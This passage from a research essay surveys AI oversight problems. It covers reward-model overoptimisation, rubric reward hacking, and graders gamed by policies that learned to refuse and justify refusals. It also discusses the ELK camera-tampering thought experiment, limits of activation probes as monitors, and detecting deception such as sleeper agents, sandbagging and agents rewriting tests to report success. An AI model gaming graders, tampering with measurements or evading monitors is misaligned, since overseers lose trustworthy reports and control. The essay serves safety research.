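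The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. For best-of-*n* sampling, a simple formula fitted the gold score:

gold score = *d*(α − β*d*)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The distance *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original. The gold score peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. The researchers chose the formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the result at 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve that includes a logarithm: gold score = *d*(α − β log *d*).

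Larger reward models and more comparisons helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, a reward model learned almost nothing. A larger language model made surprisingly little difference to the overoptimisation.

Independent, normally distributed noise cannot make the gold score fall, because expected quality would then always rise with the proxy score. Gao and colleagues attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, where the language model produces answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. Their experiment could not measure a further source of error, the gap between the gold reward model's scores and what people wanted, because it used those scores to define quality.

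### Graders that reason

Many developers now use a language model as the reward model, and some let it reason at length before it gives a score. One might hope that a reward model that has to explain its scores would attend to what makes an answer good.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested that hope with a setup like Gao's. Their gold judge, OpenAI's open language model gpt-oss-120b, scored answers from 0 to 9, and they trained smaller graders to predict those scores. Some graders gave a score immediately, while others had also learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning and wrote out their own before scoring. After training, the two kinds differed only slightly in how well they agreed with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers.

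The two kinds of grader had very different effects when used for training. Language models trained against the graders that did not reason repeated the pattern of 2022. Their scores from the grader rose, but their scores from the gold judge eventually fell. Models trained against reasoning graders earned very high scores from the gold judge too, but their answers showed that they had learned to refuse requests and justify the refusals in a way the judges accepted. One small model trained this way beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark judged by a different language model, GPT-4.1.

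The gold curve did not reveal the overoptimisation because the gold judge shared the proxy's weakness. A curve like Gao's can reveal overoptimisation only when the gold standard's mistakes differ from the proxy's. The experiment also shows that accuracy on a fixed set of answers can reveal little about a grader, because those answers did not come from a language model trained to exploit it.

### Graders with a rubric

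Another approach is to give the grader a *rubric*, a list of criteria for a particular question. For a question about chest pain, one criterion might be whether the answer recommends calling an ambulance. The grader decides which criteria the answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. This makes the standard easier to inspect than a single score for overall quality does.

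In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained language models on medical and science questions with either a weak grader or a strong one. A panel of three more capable language models from different companies checked the results. Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share of newly credited criteria for which all three panel models rejected the credit. With the weak grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

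The graders made a few recurring types of error. A grader might give full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, fill in a claim that the answer had only hinted at, or accept any mention of the right topic in place of the specific claim. The weak grader made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions by type.

Then the researchers asked the panel to compare the language model's answers before and after training with the strong grader. The panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the medical questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when it did not. On seven-point scales, the trained model's answers scored 1.07 points higher than the original's for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

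The rubrics probably explain much of this. About 90% of their weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Only 8.6% depended on an answer being correct or leaving something out. Listing what a good answer should mention is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. A language model can therefore raise its score by adding material, and the trained models did write longer answers with more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues call this evidence correlational because they did not retrain the models with different rubrics.

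Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same rise and fall with a different check. They trained an 8-billion-parameter language model on medical rubrics and tested it on other medical questions. Its score from the training grader climbed to 72%, while its score from a stronger judge not used in training peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined. An overly strict judge would have lowered the scores throughout training, so strictness alone does not explain the decline.

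Their remedy is to leave out a random 30–50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick earns a reward every time. On science questions, this raised the average score the stronger judge gave late in training from 50.4% to about 57%. Scores still fell 16 to 18 points from their peak, compared with 21.5 without the remedy.

Rubric scores always lie between 0 and 1, so the rare, extreme scores that Kwa and colleagues analyse cannot be the cause. More likely, the language model learns to produce the signs of a good answer without the other qualities that make an answer good. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and padding among the typical results of this.

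A grader that judged what makes an answer good would check whether each claim was true and relevant to the question. The strong grader evidently does this more than the weak one, but it still accepts a mention of the topic in place of the claim, as a detector would. The panel's reversal suggests that a grader's understanding is of little use if its instructions are to count signs. The panel members could apparently tell that the trained model's answers were worse, but preferred them anyway when they had a rubric to apply, like the fire investigators who went straight from crazed glass to arson.

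A weakness of this evidence is that the standard came from a panel of other language models. Mahmoud and colleagues found that the panel agreed with medical and science experts on individual criteria about as well as experts agree with one another, but that check did not cover the panel's overall preferences. The models on the panel may also share blind spots, as the judges in Liu's experiment did.

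### The diamond and the camera

In the examples so far, the overseers could have caught the errors with enough time and expertise. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, consider a case where they could not. In their thought experiment, an AI system operates a vault full of complicated machinery that protects a diamond. The owner can watch the diamond through a camera but cannot follow what the machinery does.

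The system contains a *predictor*, a neural network that takes the camera's footage so far and a possible plan of action and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, a second network learns to predict their ratings, and the system carries out the plan with the highest predicted rating. Some plans stop a thief, while others let the thief take the diamond but tamper with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond. If the fake is good enough, both kinds of plan get the same rating, and the system may choose to tamper with the camera because that is easier.

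To predict what a tampered camera will show, the predictor has to account for the tampering, so it must in some sense have the information that the owner lacks. In the terms used for fire investigators, it seems to have a state model of the vault. The problem of *eliciting latent knowledge* is how to train an AI system to report such information truthfully.

The obvious approach is to add a *reporter*, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" The trainers reward correct answers when they know what happened, and hope the reporter will stay truthful when they can't check.

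Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that could result. The *direct translator* finds the information about the diamond in the predictor's internal state, *z*, and puts it into human terms. The *human simulator* uses only the video the predictor predicts, *v*(*z*), and works out what a person watching it would believe.

| What happens in the vault | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Can the trainers check? |
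|---|---|---|---|
| The thief fails | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes it in plain view | No | No | Yes |
| The thief takes it behind a perfect fake | No | Yes | No |

The reporters differ only in the last row, which cannot be in the training data. Their training scores are therefore identical and do not favour the truthful one.

### Why more labels do not help

Adding a million more videos would not distinguish the direct translator from the human simulator. Trainers can label a video only if they can tell what happened in it, and both reporters answer correctly in those cases. If the trainers sometimes make mistakes, extra data can even favor the human simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes while the direct translator is penalized for correct answers.

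The trainers could try to collect better labels. For example, one person could operate the vault, tamper with the camera in a way that would fool a colleague, and then label the video truthfully. This would catch a reporter that imitates a casual viewer, but not one that imitates an extremely careful viewer who considers every trick a person could think of. AI assistants could help people understand more tricks, but a reporter could then imitate a viewer with AI assistants. Each improvement lets people check more cases, but the human simulator can learn to answer those cases correctly too. The two reporters still give different answers wherever the predictor relies on something that even the assisted viewer does not understand.

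Training would not necessarily produce the human simulator. The direct translator might well be easier to learn, because it needs only a kind of dictionary between the predictor's concepts and ours, whereas the human simulator needs a whole model of how people reason. Christiano and colleagues reply that the dictionary could become very long if the predictor represents the world in an unfamiliar way, for instance as individual atoms. They wanted a method that works in the worst case and rejected any proposal for which they could describe one plausible failure, so a method they rejected might still work on most real systems.

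In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, where they worked, offered prizes for new proposals. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes. One proposal that received an honourable mention uses the last row of the table. If two situations produce exactly the same video, but the diamond is safe in one and gone in the other, the human simulator has to give the same answer in both, while the direct translator gives different answers. Trainers could therefore reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, even without knowing which answers are right.

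The counterexample is a reporter that varies its answers at random. It works out which events a viewer would consider possible given the video, then uses the predictor's internal state as a source of randomness to choose one. Variation was rewarded as a sign of truthfulness, and this reporter's answers vary as much as the trainers could want without showing what happened to the diamond.

### Telling real from faked results

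In *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, the Alignment Research Center then tried a different idea. Normally, a video shows a safe diamond because the diamond is safe. When it shows one because of tampering, something different must be happening inside the predictor, and an overseer might be able to detect the difference without understanding how the tampering works.

An analogy from number theory shows how this could fail. The Fermat test checks whether a number *n* is prime by picking a smaller number *a* at random and seeing whether *a*ⁿ leaves remainder *a* when divided by *n*. Every prime passes. Composite numbers nearly always fail for some choice of *a*, but a few, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every choice. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because 2, 10 and 16, which are one less than its factors, all happen to divide 560. Someone who searched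 for a number that passed the test and also had some property rare among primes might end up with a Carmichael number.

Mathematicians have better tests that distinguish primes from the composite numbers that pass the Fermat test, but there is no obvious automatic way to derive one of those tests from the Fermat test. Similarly, a predictor might forecast the same video for two different reasons, and a reporter might have no efficient way to work out from the predictor which reason applied. Rewarding honesty would not help then, because the reporter could not efficiently find the honest answer. The post's author guessed that there was perhaps a 20% chance of a general theorem that rules this out and is strong enough to deal with tampering. Without such a theorem, overseers can still install many independent sensors and try to make tampering harder than doing the job properly. That may work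 for a long time, but it relies on the sensors withstanding a system that is in effect searching for ways around them.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the thought experiment into something researchers could test. One of its four datasets consists of short computer programs in which a "vault" starts out containing a "diamond". Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and its printed description. In one program, the thief's code replaces the diamond with an equally hard rock, and other code rigs the shine and description measurements to give the results a diamond would, so all three measurements indicate that the diamond is still there.

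Each dataset has a *trusted* part, where nobody has tampered and the measurements are correct, and a larger *untrusted* part, where some of the good results are fake. A detection method can use the measurements in both parts, but the researchers withhold the ground truth for the untrusted part. They score the method by AUROC, which here is the chance that it ranks a real success above a faked one.

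One method assumes that tampering often fools only some of the measurements. If two measurements indicate a diamond and the third does not, someone has probably interfered. The researchers trained a probe to recognise such cases from a language model's activations, then used it on cases where all the measurements agreed. It did best on a dataset of stories about an AI system that has to meet a profit target and may deceive the auditors instead. It was still far from perfect, but a probe trained with the ground truth was nearly perfect, so the activations contained the information and it was just hard to find without the right labels. Probes trained only on the trusted stories scored below 0.5, so they usually ranked the fakes above the real successes.

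Four methods beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs, but none made much progress on the more realistic task of deciding whether a program that passes its tests is correct. The researchers also wrote or commissioned the tampering themselves, so the datasets do not show what an AI system would come up with under the pressure of training.

More recent work has produced at least one warning sign that requires no outside judge. Mahmoud and colleagues had their language models write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely the same models were to write those answers without it. During training, this measure rose and fell with the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97) and peaked within 100 steps of the panel's peak. Developers can use it to decide roughly when to stop training, but not to pick out a bad answer. Other researchers train probes to detect from a language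 model's activations whether it treats a statement as true. If the probes really detect this, they would be direct translators for single sentences.

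## What a probe shows about a neural network

Probes are easy to make and often score very well. But the same score can be consistent with several explanations of what is happening inside a network, and an overseer who assumes the wrong one may trust a probe in situations where it doesn't work.

Let *h*₁ to *h*_d be a network's activations at a given layer and token. (In Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google, *d* is 2,304.) A *linear probe* computes

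*p* = σ(*w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*_d*h*_d + *b*)

where σ is the logistic function from the reward-model formula and *p* is the estimated probability that the state is present. To train the probe, an engineer runs the network on labelled texts, records the activations, and adjusts the weights *w* and the constant *b* until texts with the state get a high *p* and the others a low one. The network itself does not change. She then tests the probe on labelled texts that she kept out of the training. If we picture the activations as a point in a space of *d* dimensions, the weights define a direction in that space, and the probe measures how far along it the point lies.

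### Four things a good score might mean

Suppose a probe meant to detect users planning a cyberattack has an AUROC of 0.98. The table lists four conclusions someone might draw, from weakest to strongest, and the test each one needs.

| Claim | Name | Test |
|---|---|---|
| The information is present in the activations | Weak decodability | Score the probe on new examples of the same kind |
| The probe still reads it when the inputs change | Strong decodability | Change whatever the state depends on, and score the same probe without retraining it |
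| The network uses it | Steerability | Shift the activations along the probe's direction, and see if the output changes as it would if the state had changed |
| The network represents the state as such | No agreed name | Apply the four working criteria for a state model |

The names come from Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations*. They studied π0.5, a network that controls a robot arm using camera images and a written instruction, and trained a probe to estimate how much of a task remained. In simulated tasks like those in its training data, the probe's estimates accounted for 95% of the variation in how much remained, so progress was weakly decodable.

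The researchers then kept the images the same but changed the instruction, for example from putting the pear on the plate to putting the apple on it. Although the robot had made no progress with the apple, the probe's reading hardly changed. A probe trained on such swaps at a deeper layer did respond to them, but it accounted for only 33% of the variation on ordinary runs.

The original probe may not have been wrong. When the researchers ran the robot with a swapped instruction, it still reached for the original fruit in all ten trials. The probe didn't respond to the new word, but it may have been tracking progress on what the robot was doing. A counterfactual test needs a correct answer for the changed input, and here that answer depends on whether "progress" means progress on the instruction or on the robot's actual task.

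The steerability test shifted the activations to move the probe's reading forward by a fifth of the task. Adding *cw*/‖*w*‖² to the activations raises the weighted sum by exactly *c*, because *w* · *w* = ‖*w*‖². Readings from probes at later layers did not change, and the arm did not switch to the movements of a later stage. The test used only one direction, one layer and one strength, so a different intervention might have worked.

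### Control tasks and untrained networks

Even weak decodability takes some care to establish, because a flexible probe can learn a task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that read each word's part of speech from ELMo, a language model. For comparison, they made a *control task* by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so "dog" might be tagged as an adverb wherever it appeared. Nothing in ELMo's training would have led it to represent these tags, so a probe could get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

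A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the random tags. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the gap between the two scores *selectivity*. The more complex probe was slightly more accurate on real parts of speech, but its selectivity was only 4.5 points, compared with 26 for the linear probe. Its accuracy was therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo.

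Researchers still use control tasks and adapt them to the shortcut they suspect. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether activations copied from a point in a language model's written reasoning will help the model answer directly. Copies from earlier points help more often, so a probe could do well by identifying the position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among activations from the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 in AUROC on one model and 0.26 on another.

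A control task does not rule out that a probe could have read the information just as well from an untrained network. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) point out in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that a weighted sum of enough random combinations of the inputs can approximate almost any smooth quantity. In their simulation, a linear probe could recover two hidden coordinates almost perfectly from an untrained network with about 100 units in its hidden layer.

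They suggest also predicting the activations from the coordinates, the reverse of what an ordinary probe does. In a network trained under a penalty on large weights, the coordinates accounted for 99% of the variation in the activations, compared with about 20% in the untrained network. The ordinary probe did equally well on both because both contained the coordinates, but only the trained network had organised its activations around them.

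Real networks fell in between. Kutluozen and colleagues gave DINOv3, an image network, cartoon scenes of people and animals. A linear probe recovered their positions well, accounting for 88% of the variation, compared with 33% for the same network with random weights, or 66% when the probe was better tuned. In the backward direction, the positions accounted for 18% of the variation in DINOv3's activations and 2% in the random network's. Training had raised both figures, but the positions still left most of the variation in DINOv3's activations unexplained. DINOv3 may still represent position well, since a general image network also has to represent colour, texture and much else.

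The same researchers conclude that an accurate linear probe is neither sufficient nor necessary evidence of a linear representation. It isn't necessary because a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions, and the overlap can defeat a linear probe even when each feature has its own direction. A probe can also fail because the engineer trained it to detect the wrong feature. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) describes a network trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%.

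One argument supports trusting linear probes more than this. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, argue that language models pass much of their information between parts through linear operations, so anything a later part reads this way must lie along directions that stay the same across contexts. They trained a small network on division with remainders and replaced its usual linear output stage with a nonlinear one. In a run where the network was about 95% accurate, a linear probe for the answer was about 20% accurate. The argument explains why probes so often succeed on information the network uses. It does not show that the network uses everything a linear probe can read, so an overseer who infers use from a successful probe may be wrong.

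### Deleting what the probe reads

Researchers can test whether a network uses some information by deleting it and checking whether the network performs worse. They often do this by *ablation* of the probe's direction, which means removing the part of the activations that lies along *w*. They conclude that the network needed the information if it then performs badly, and that it did not if its performance is unchanged.

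*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that neither conclusion follows. Suppose a network stores the same number *y* in two places, so that its activations are (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first copy. Ablating that copy leaves (0, *y*). The old probe now fails, but a new one can read *y* perfectly from the second copy. Although *y* is still there, the network's performance collapses if later layers rely on the first copy and stays the same if they rely on the second.

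Jiang trained small networks on tasks such as *parity*, which is whether a string of digits has contained an odd or even number of ones so far. In one network, a probe for parity scored 0.987, and a new probe scored 0.988 after Jiang deleted one direction. Jiang then repeated the deletion, fitting a new probe each time, until no linear probe could beat chance or the number of deleted directions reached 100. Across parity and a task about reordering three objects, deleting one direction reduced the networks' above-chance accuracy by at most 4.9%. Deleting the whole set reduced it by 78–98% in nine of ten combinations of task and network. Deleting equally many random directions reduced it by under 4%, so the networks had needed the information that the probes detected.

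There was one instructive exception. In a single training run, deleting 23 directions reduced new probes to chance, and the network still solved the task. The information had been easy to read at that layer, but the network did not need it there in any form a linear probe could find. (It may have survived in a nonlinear form, which this method cannot remove.)

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined what a probe's direction is made of. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer factual questions incorrectly, and used a probe that separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. They then used a second network, called a *sparse autoencoder*, to break activations down into a sum of more basic features from a set of 16,384. They ranked the features by how closely each aligned with the probe's direction, and separately by how much small changes in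 each affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both lists, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

Removing 16 of the shared features changed the model's answer on 13% of statements, compared with 6% for features that ranked high only for the probe and 1% for random features. But the features that ranked high only for the probe moved the probe's reading about five times as far as the shared ones did. An engineer who inspected the probe's largest components would therefore have looked mostly at parts with little influence on the model's answer.

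That result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18% of answers, so the model used at least some of what the probe read. A selection of features that also took account of how strongly each was active changed nearly as many, at 17.6%. The experiment covers only one layer of one model, and the changes did not make the model more honest, since nearly all were from "True" to "False", whether or not "False" was correct.

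### Detecting and steering

A direction that is excellent for detection can be a poor way to change behaviour. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma 2 2B about real places and invented ones, such as the capital of Norlandia. From the fifth layer on, a linear probe separated the two perfectly, yet the model made up answers about invented things in roughly 70% of cases. The average difference between the model's activations for invented and real things also separated them perfectly, but adding it to the activations made the model refuse even less often.

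A direction built from words typical of refusals was better at making the model decline, but it was nearly at a right angle (about 83°) to a detection direction built in a similar way. By contrast, for the choice between two ways of formatting computer-readable output, a single direction both detected the format and switched it every time. Galeone and colleagues warn that the angle does not predict which behaviours an engineer can steer. The failure to trigger refusals also does not show that the information about invented places goes unused, since the model may use it for something other than deciding whether to refuse.

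Results on deception show a similar split. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama 3.1 70B scenarios with an incentive to mislead but no instruction to do so. Probes that read the activations while the model was answering separated deceptive from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.98, compared with 0.60 for probes that read the last token of the prompt. But the last token of the prompt gave the best directions for steering. Steering against a direction taken from there made 86% of the fabricated answers honest, and steering against the matching direction from instructed deception made 97% honest. Random directions made 35% honest, so some of that effect came merely from disturbing the model. The samples of fabricated answers were also small.

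### The fever argument

A probe used only as an alarm could warn of a dangerous plan even if it reads something that the network computes and never uses again. Doctors similarly check for fever as a sign of infection, although fever does not cause the infection.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept this argument for detection in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks. Their example is "sleeper agents", models that researchers trained to behave normally until a trigger appeared, such as a prompt giving the year as 2024. A simple probe detected the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 0.99. The researchers needed only pairs of short exchanges to build it, such as one in which the model answers "yes" when asked whether it is doing something dangerous and one in which it answers "no". They attributed the probe's success to the large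 distance between the triggered and normal activations, which would have let many other directions separate them too. A model that acquired its bad behaviour in some other way might be harder to detect.

The robot's progress probe is an even better example, because it failed both the counterfactual test and the steering test. Bhardwaj and colleagues turned it into an alarm that goes off when the probe's estimate of the remaining work is well above what the elapsed time suggests. They disturbed the camera images partway through a task with blur, noise, colour shifts or obstructions. The alarm separated disturbed runs from normal ones with an AUROC of 0.91, or 0.85 on tasks held out from training. On new kinds of disturbance, its AUROC was 0.96, compared with 0.89 for the better of two detectors trained on labelled examples of other disturbances.

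A readout that the robot apparently did not use was therefore a good alarm for spoiled images. It is less clear whether it would work as well for other failures. The probe read the network's earliest layer and relied mostly on the images, so it may have responded to the blur rather than to the robot's difficulty. Such an alarm would still be useful for detecting dirty lenses, but it might miss a robot that was failing with a clear view.

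The fever argument holds when the user wants to detect a state, not change it, and when the state still produces the signal as it did when someone checked the alarm. For detection, it doesn't matter whether the network uses the signal. But the argument doesn't show that the signal will work in a new setting. A patient with a weakened immune system can have a serious infection without a fever, because the infection no longer produces the usual response. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes the corresponding problem in language models, where a monitor tied to one internal feature misses cases in which the model reaches the same output through other features. Luikham found a large gap of this kind in probes that sorted answers into fabrications, omissions and honest replies. The probes recognised every fabrication the model had been told to produce, but only 16% of those it produced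 unprompted.

The network can also change after a probe is trained. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two small open models, then updated the models in ways that companies often do, without changing the probes. Storing the models' weights less precisely did little harm. After *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, the AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 43–54% of cases. A small fall can matter when the state is rare and the threshold has to be strict. Across all the updates, the median AUROC of the probes for harmful requests fell by only 0.024, but their median detection rate at a false positive rate of 1% fell by ten percentage points.

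New probes recovered most of the lost accuracy, so most of the information had survived but moved to a different direction. Whether a signal moves might depend on whether the network uses it. Fine-tuning that disrupts a signal the network needs will tend to make its outputs worse, so training favours changes that preserve the signal or adjust later layers to match. This means a signal the network uses can still move, but there is no similar pressure to preserve a signal it doesn't use. Probes related to refusal, a behaviour that other researchers have steered through a single direction, suffered large drops in only 8% of Duan's cases, compared with 57% for probes that looked for personal information. That fits the explanation, but Duan did not test which signals the models used.

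This kind of failure is easy to repair once someone notices it. Duan restored all 111 failed probes in one set of tests by realigning the activations, without new labels. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) finds that training a new probe on the new model usually works best when developers still have the original labelled texts.

Training a network to lower a probe's score is more dangerous than ordinary fine-tuning because the score can fall while the unwanted behaviour continues. Similarly, paracetamol can lower a patient's temperature even when an antibiotic isn't working. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that this can happen with a fixed probe as the network's activations drift. The researchers therefore also tried updating the probe after each change to the model, so that it would keep tracking the behaviour.

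A low score may not even mean that the network has changed. In *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (2026), a probe passed its initial check at one position in the text, but training used its score at another, where it had never worked. That score was about one in a billion from the first recorded step onwards, while every model trained with the probe learned to cheat. Anyone watching only the score would have seen no sign of the cheating. An overseer can guard against this by regularly giving the current network cases in which she knows the state is present and checking that the probe still detects it.

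## Lie detectors for language models

To check a lie-detecting probe, an overseer needs cases in which she knows that the AI model was lying. It is harder to be sure of a lie than of a request for a cyberattack, which she can write herself. A statement is a lie only if the speaker doesn't believe it, and researchers have no agreed way to find out what a language model believes.

### Falsehoods, lies and deception

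A statement is false if it doesn't match the facts, whatever the speaker thinks. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual philosophical definitions of lying and deceiving. A speaker *lies* by asserting to somebody something she doesn't believe, and *deceives* by intentionally causing somebody to hold a false belief. A footballer who feints to the left deceives a defender without saying anything. A chatbot that names last year's champion as the current one is mistaken, not lying. Fiction and role-play aren't lies either, because the speaker doesn't present the words as true.

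A *knowing falsehood* is a statement that an AI model makes while believing it false. The term doesn't require a listener or an intention to deceive, so it covers more than lying. A knowing falsehood can be true by accident, for example if a model that wrongly believes Sydney is the capital of Australia says "Canberra" to mislead.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) defines *strategic deception* as a systematic attempt to give someone a false belief in order to bring about some outcome. For instance, an AI model might deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities because it expects its developers to release it if it looks harmless. A model that could plan this might also get around the usual remedies. Flattery is easier to deal with, since developers can measure how often a model's answers flatter the user and train it to flatter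 less.

We could drop the mental terms and call any output deceptive if it predictably misleads people. But then, as Williams and colleagues point out, we would have little reason to look inside the network, since its outputs and their effect on users would be enough to show whether it was deceptive. Smith and colleagues keep the word "belief" but use it in an undemanding sense. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, they hold that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by assuming that it does.

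### The stick insect, the dog and the poker player

Animals deceive one another in ways that take very different amounts of thought. Smith and colleagues adapt a scale that Mitchell and Thompson drew up for animals in 1986. *Passive deception* involves no behaviour. A stick insect, for example, looks like a twig and can't control this. In *conditioned deception*, the animal responds to its circumstances out of instinct or habit. A dog may whine at the door as though it needed to relieve itself, then run out and play, because it has learned that whining gets the door opened. *Tactical deception* is aimed at what someone else believes. A poker player bluffs because she expects her opponent to think she has strong cards and fold, and she wouldn't bluff if she thought he had seen her hand.

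That dependence on the other person's beliefs suggests a test. If the dog's owner makes it obvious that she doesn't believe the whining and the dog keeps whining, it is probably acting from habit. Researchers can run a similar test on an AI model by changing what it has reason to think its audience believes.

Without such a test, it is often hard to tell whether a model is acting out of habit or trying to deceive. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, training rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the model's summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, and the monitor missed it. The model may have planned to fool the monitor, or it may only have learned to write harshly about some nationalities by reflex. Smith and colleagues expect that it was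 a reflex because the training was so narrow, but the summaries would look the same either way.

### Why good test cases are scarce

Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can yet show that a detector of strategic deception works. Their argument runs roughly as follows.

1. Before anyone takes a costly step because of a detector, such as halting a release, they need to have tested it on cases with known labels.
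2. The right label depends on what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve, because the same words can come from a plan, a reflex, a performance or a mistake.
3. Researchers infer a model's beliefs by comparing its behaviour in different situations, which works only if the beliefs stay the same from one situation to the next.
4. Language models readily treat a description of a situation as an invitation to role-play, and some prompts seem to change what they believe.
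5. Researchers therefore lack cases of strategic deception that they can label with confidence.

An animal's beliefs are in one respect easier to infer than a language model's, because we know roughly what the animal wants. If a hungry dog walks past an unattended sausage, it probably hasn't noticed it. Researchers are unsure of a language model's goals as well as its beliefs. Often the best evidence that a person is lying is that her actions contradict what she says, but a chatbot in an ordinary conversation takes few actions other than talking.

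The evidence about role-play comes partly from MASK, a benchmark that pressures AI models to lie. One of its *system prompts*, the instructions a model receives before a conversation begins, casts the model as a secret agent who guards documents under the White House and has a security breach to hide. When the President asked whether everything was safe, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro said it was, and added stage directions about its rigid posture and adrenaline. This would count as dishonest on MASK, but it reads like fiction. Smith and colleagues also asked Gemini to guess the job of the person who wrote prompts like this one. It very often guessed an AI safety researcher, which it seldom did for prompts from real products. The question itself may have made Gemini suspicious, so these guesses do not prove that it doubted the scenario while playing the agent.

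In another test, the user says that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question will help him build a biological weapon, and demands a single letter. Google's Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then wrote that it was deliberately trying to disrupt his plans. A model that meant to deceive him would be unlikely to tell him so. The wrong letter may have been an attempt to refuse when only one letter was allowed, though it may also have been an attempt to deceive him that the model then revealed.

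Smith and colleagues also told Gemini that it was Alibaba's model Qwen. Gemini later said "I am Qwen" and kept to this under most questioning. But when it played the MASK characters, a simple request to stop role-playing almost always brought it back to its own identity. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same lasting effect either, so obedience to the system prompt alone doesn't explain the result well. The plain statement seems to have changed what Gemini believed about itself. If so, "I am Qwen" was false but honest, and it would be wrong to label it a lie.

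These examples are good reasons to distrust labels from particular benchmarks, but they do not show that better test cases are impossible. Smith and colleagues do not think so either.

### Five workarounds

Instead of trying to detect an intention to deceive, researchers could look for statements the model believes are false. These are much easier to elicit, and a detector for them would catch any model that deceives by making such statements, though not one that misleads with true statements. But labeling the examples still requires knowing what the model believes. If a model has been trained to give a wrong answer whenever a certain word appears, it may know the answer is wrong, or it may have learned that the word changes which answer is right. It is also unclear how a perfect detector should treat fiction.

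Researchers can easily label a response as deceptive when the model writes out a plan to mislead in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning it produces before answering. Smith and colleagues think this method works for current models, but it introduces a confounder. If every example labelled deceptive contains a written plan, a detector can learn to recognise written plans instead of deception, and the researchers will have labelled any deception without a written plan as honest. Later models may need to write down less of their reasoning.

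Researchers can also train a chosen belief into a model, usually with invented documents that treat it as fact, and then get the model to deny it. They still have to check, with only the usual methods, that the model has accepted the belief, because sometimes it does not, especially if the belief is implausible. Training the model to hide the belief more persistently makes its lying more realistic, but also removes some of the behaviour that would have confirmed the belief was there.

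AI agents that write and run software offer better evidence, because their actions can contradict their words. An agent might rewrite a test so that its faulty program passes, then report success. But realistic tasks also allow more innocent explanations, and habits learned in training may account for much of the behaviour.

Finally, detectors trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones. Smith and colleagues accept this possibility, but they object that showing it would require examples of strategic lies, which researchers lack.

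### Whether a triggered response is deceit

The "sleeper agents" of 2024, models trained to respond to a trigger, show how much a probe depends on the label. Some of them wrote code with hidden flaws when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic built probes to detect this change in behavior. For one probe, they used the question "Are you a helpful AI?", followed by either "no" or "yes". They subtracted the activations for "yes" from those for "no", then measured how far the activations for each new prompt lay along the resulting direction.

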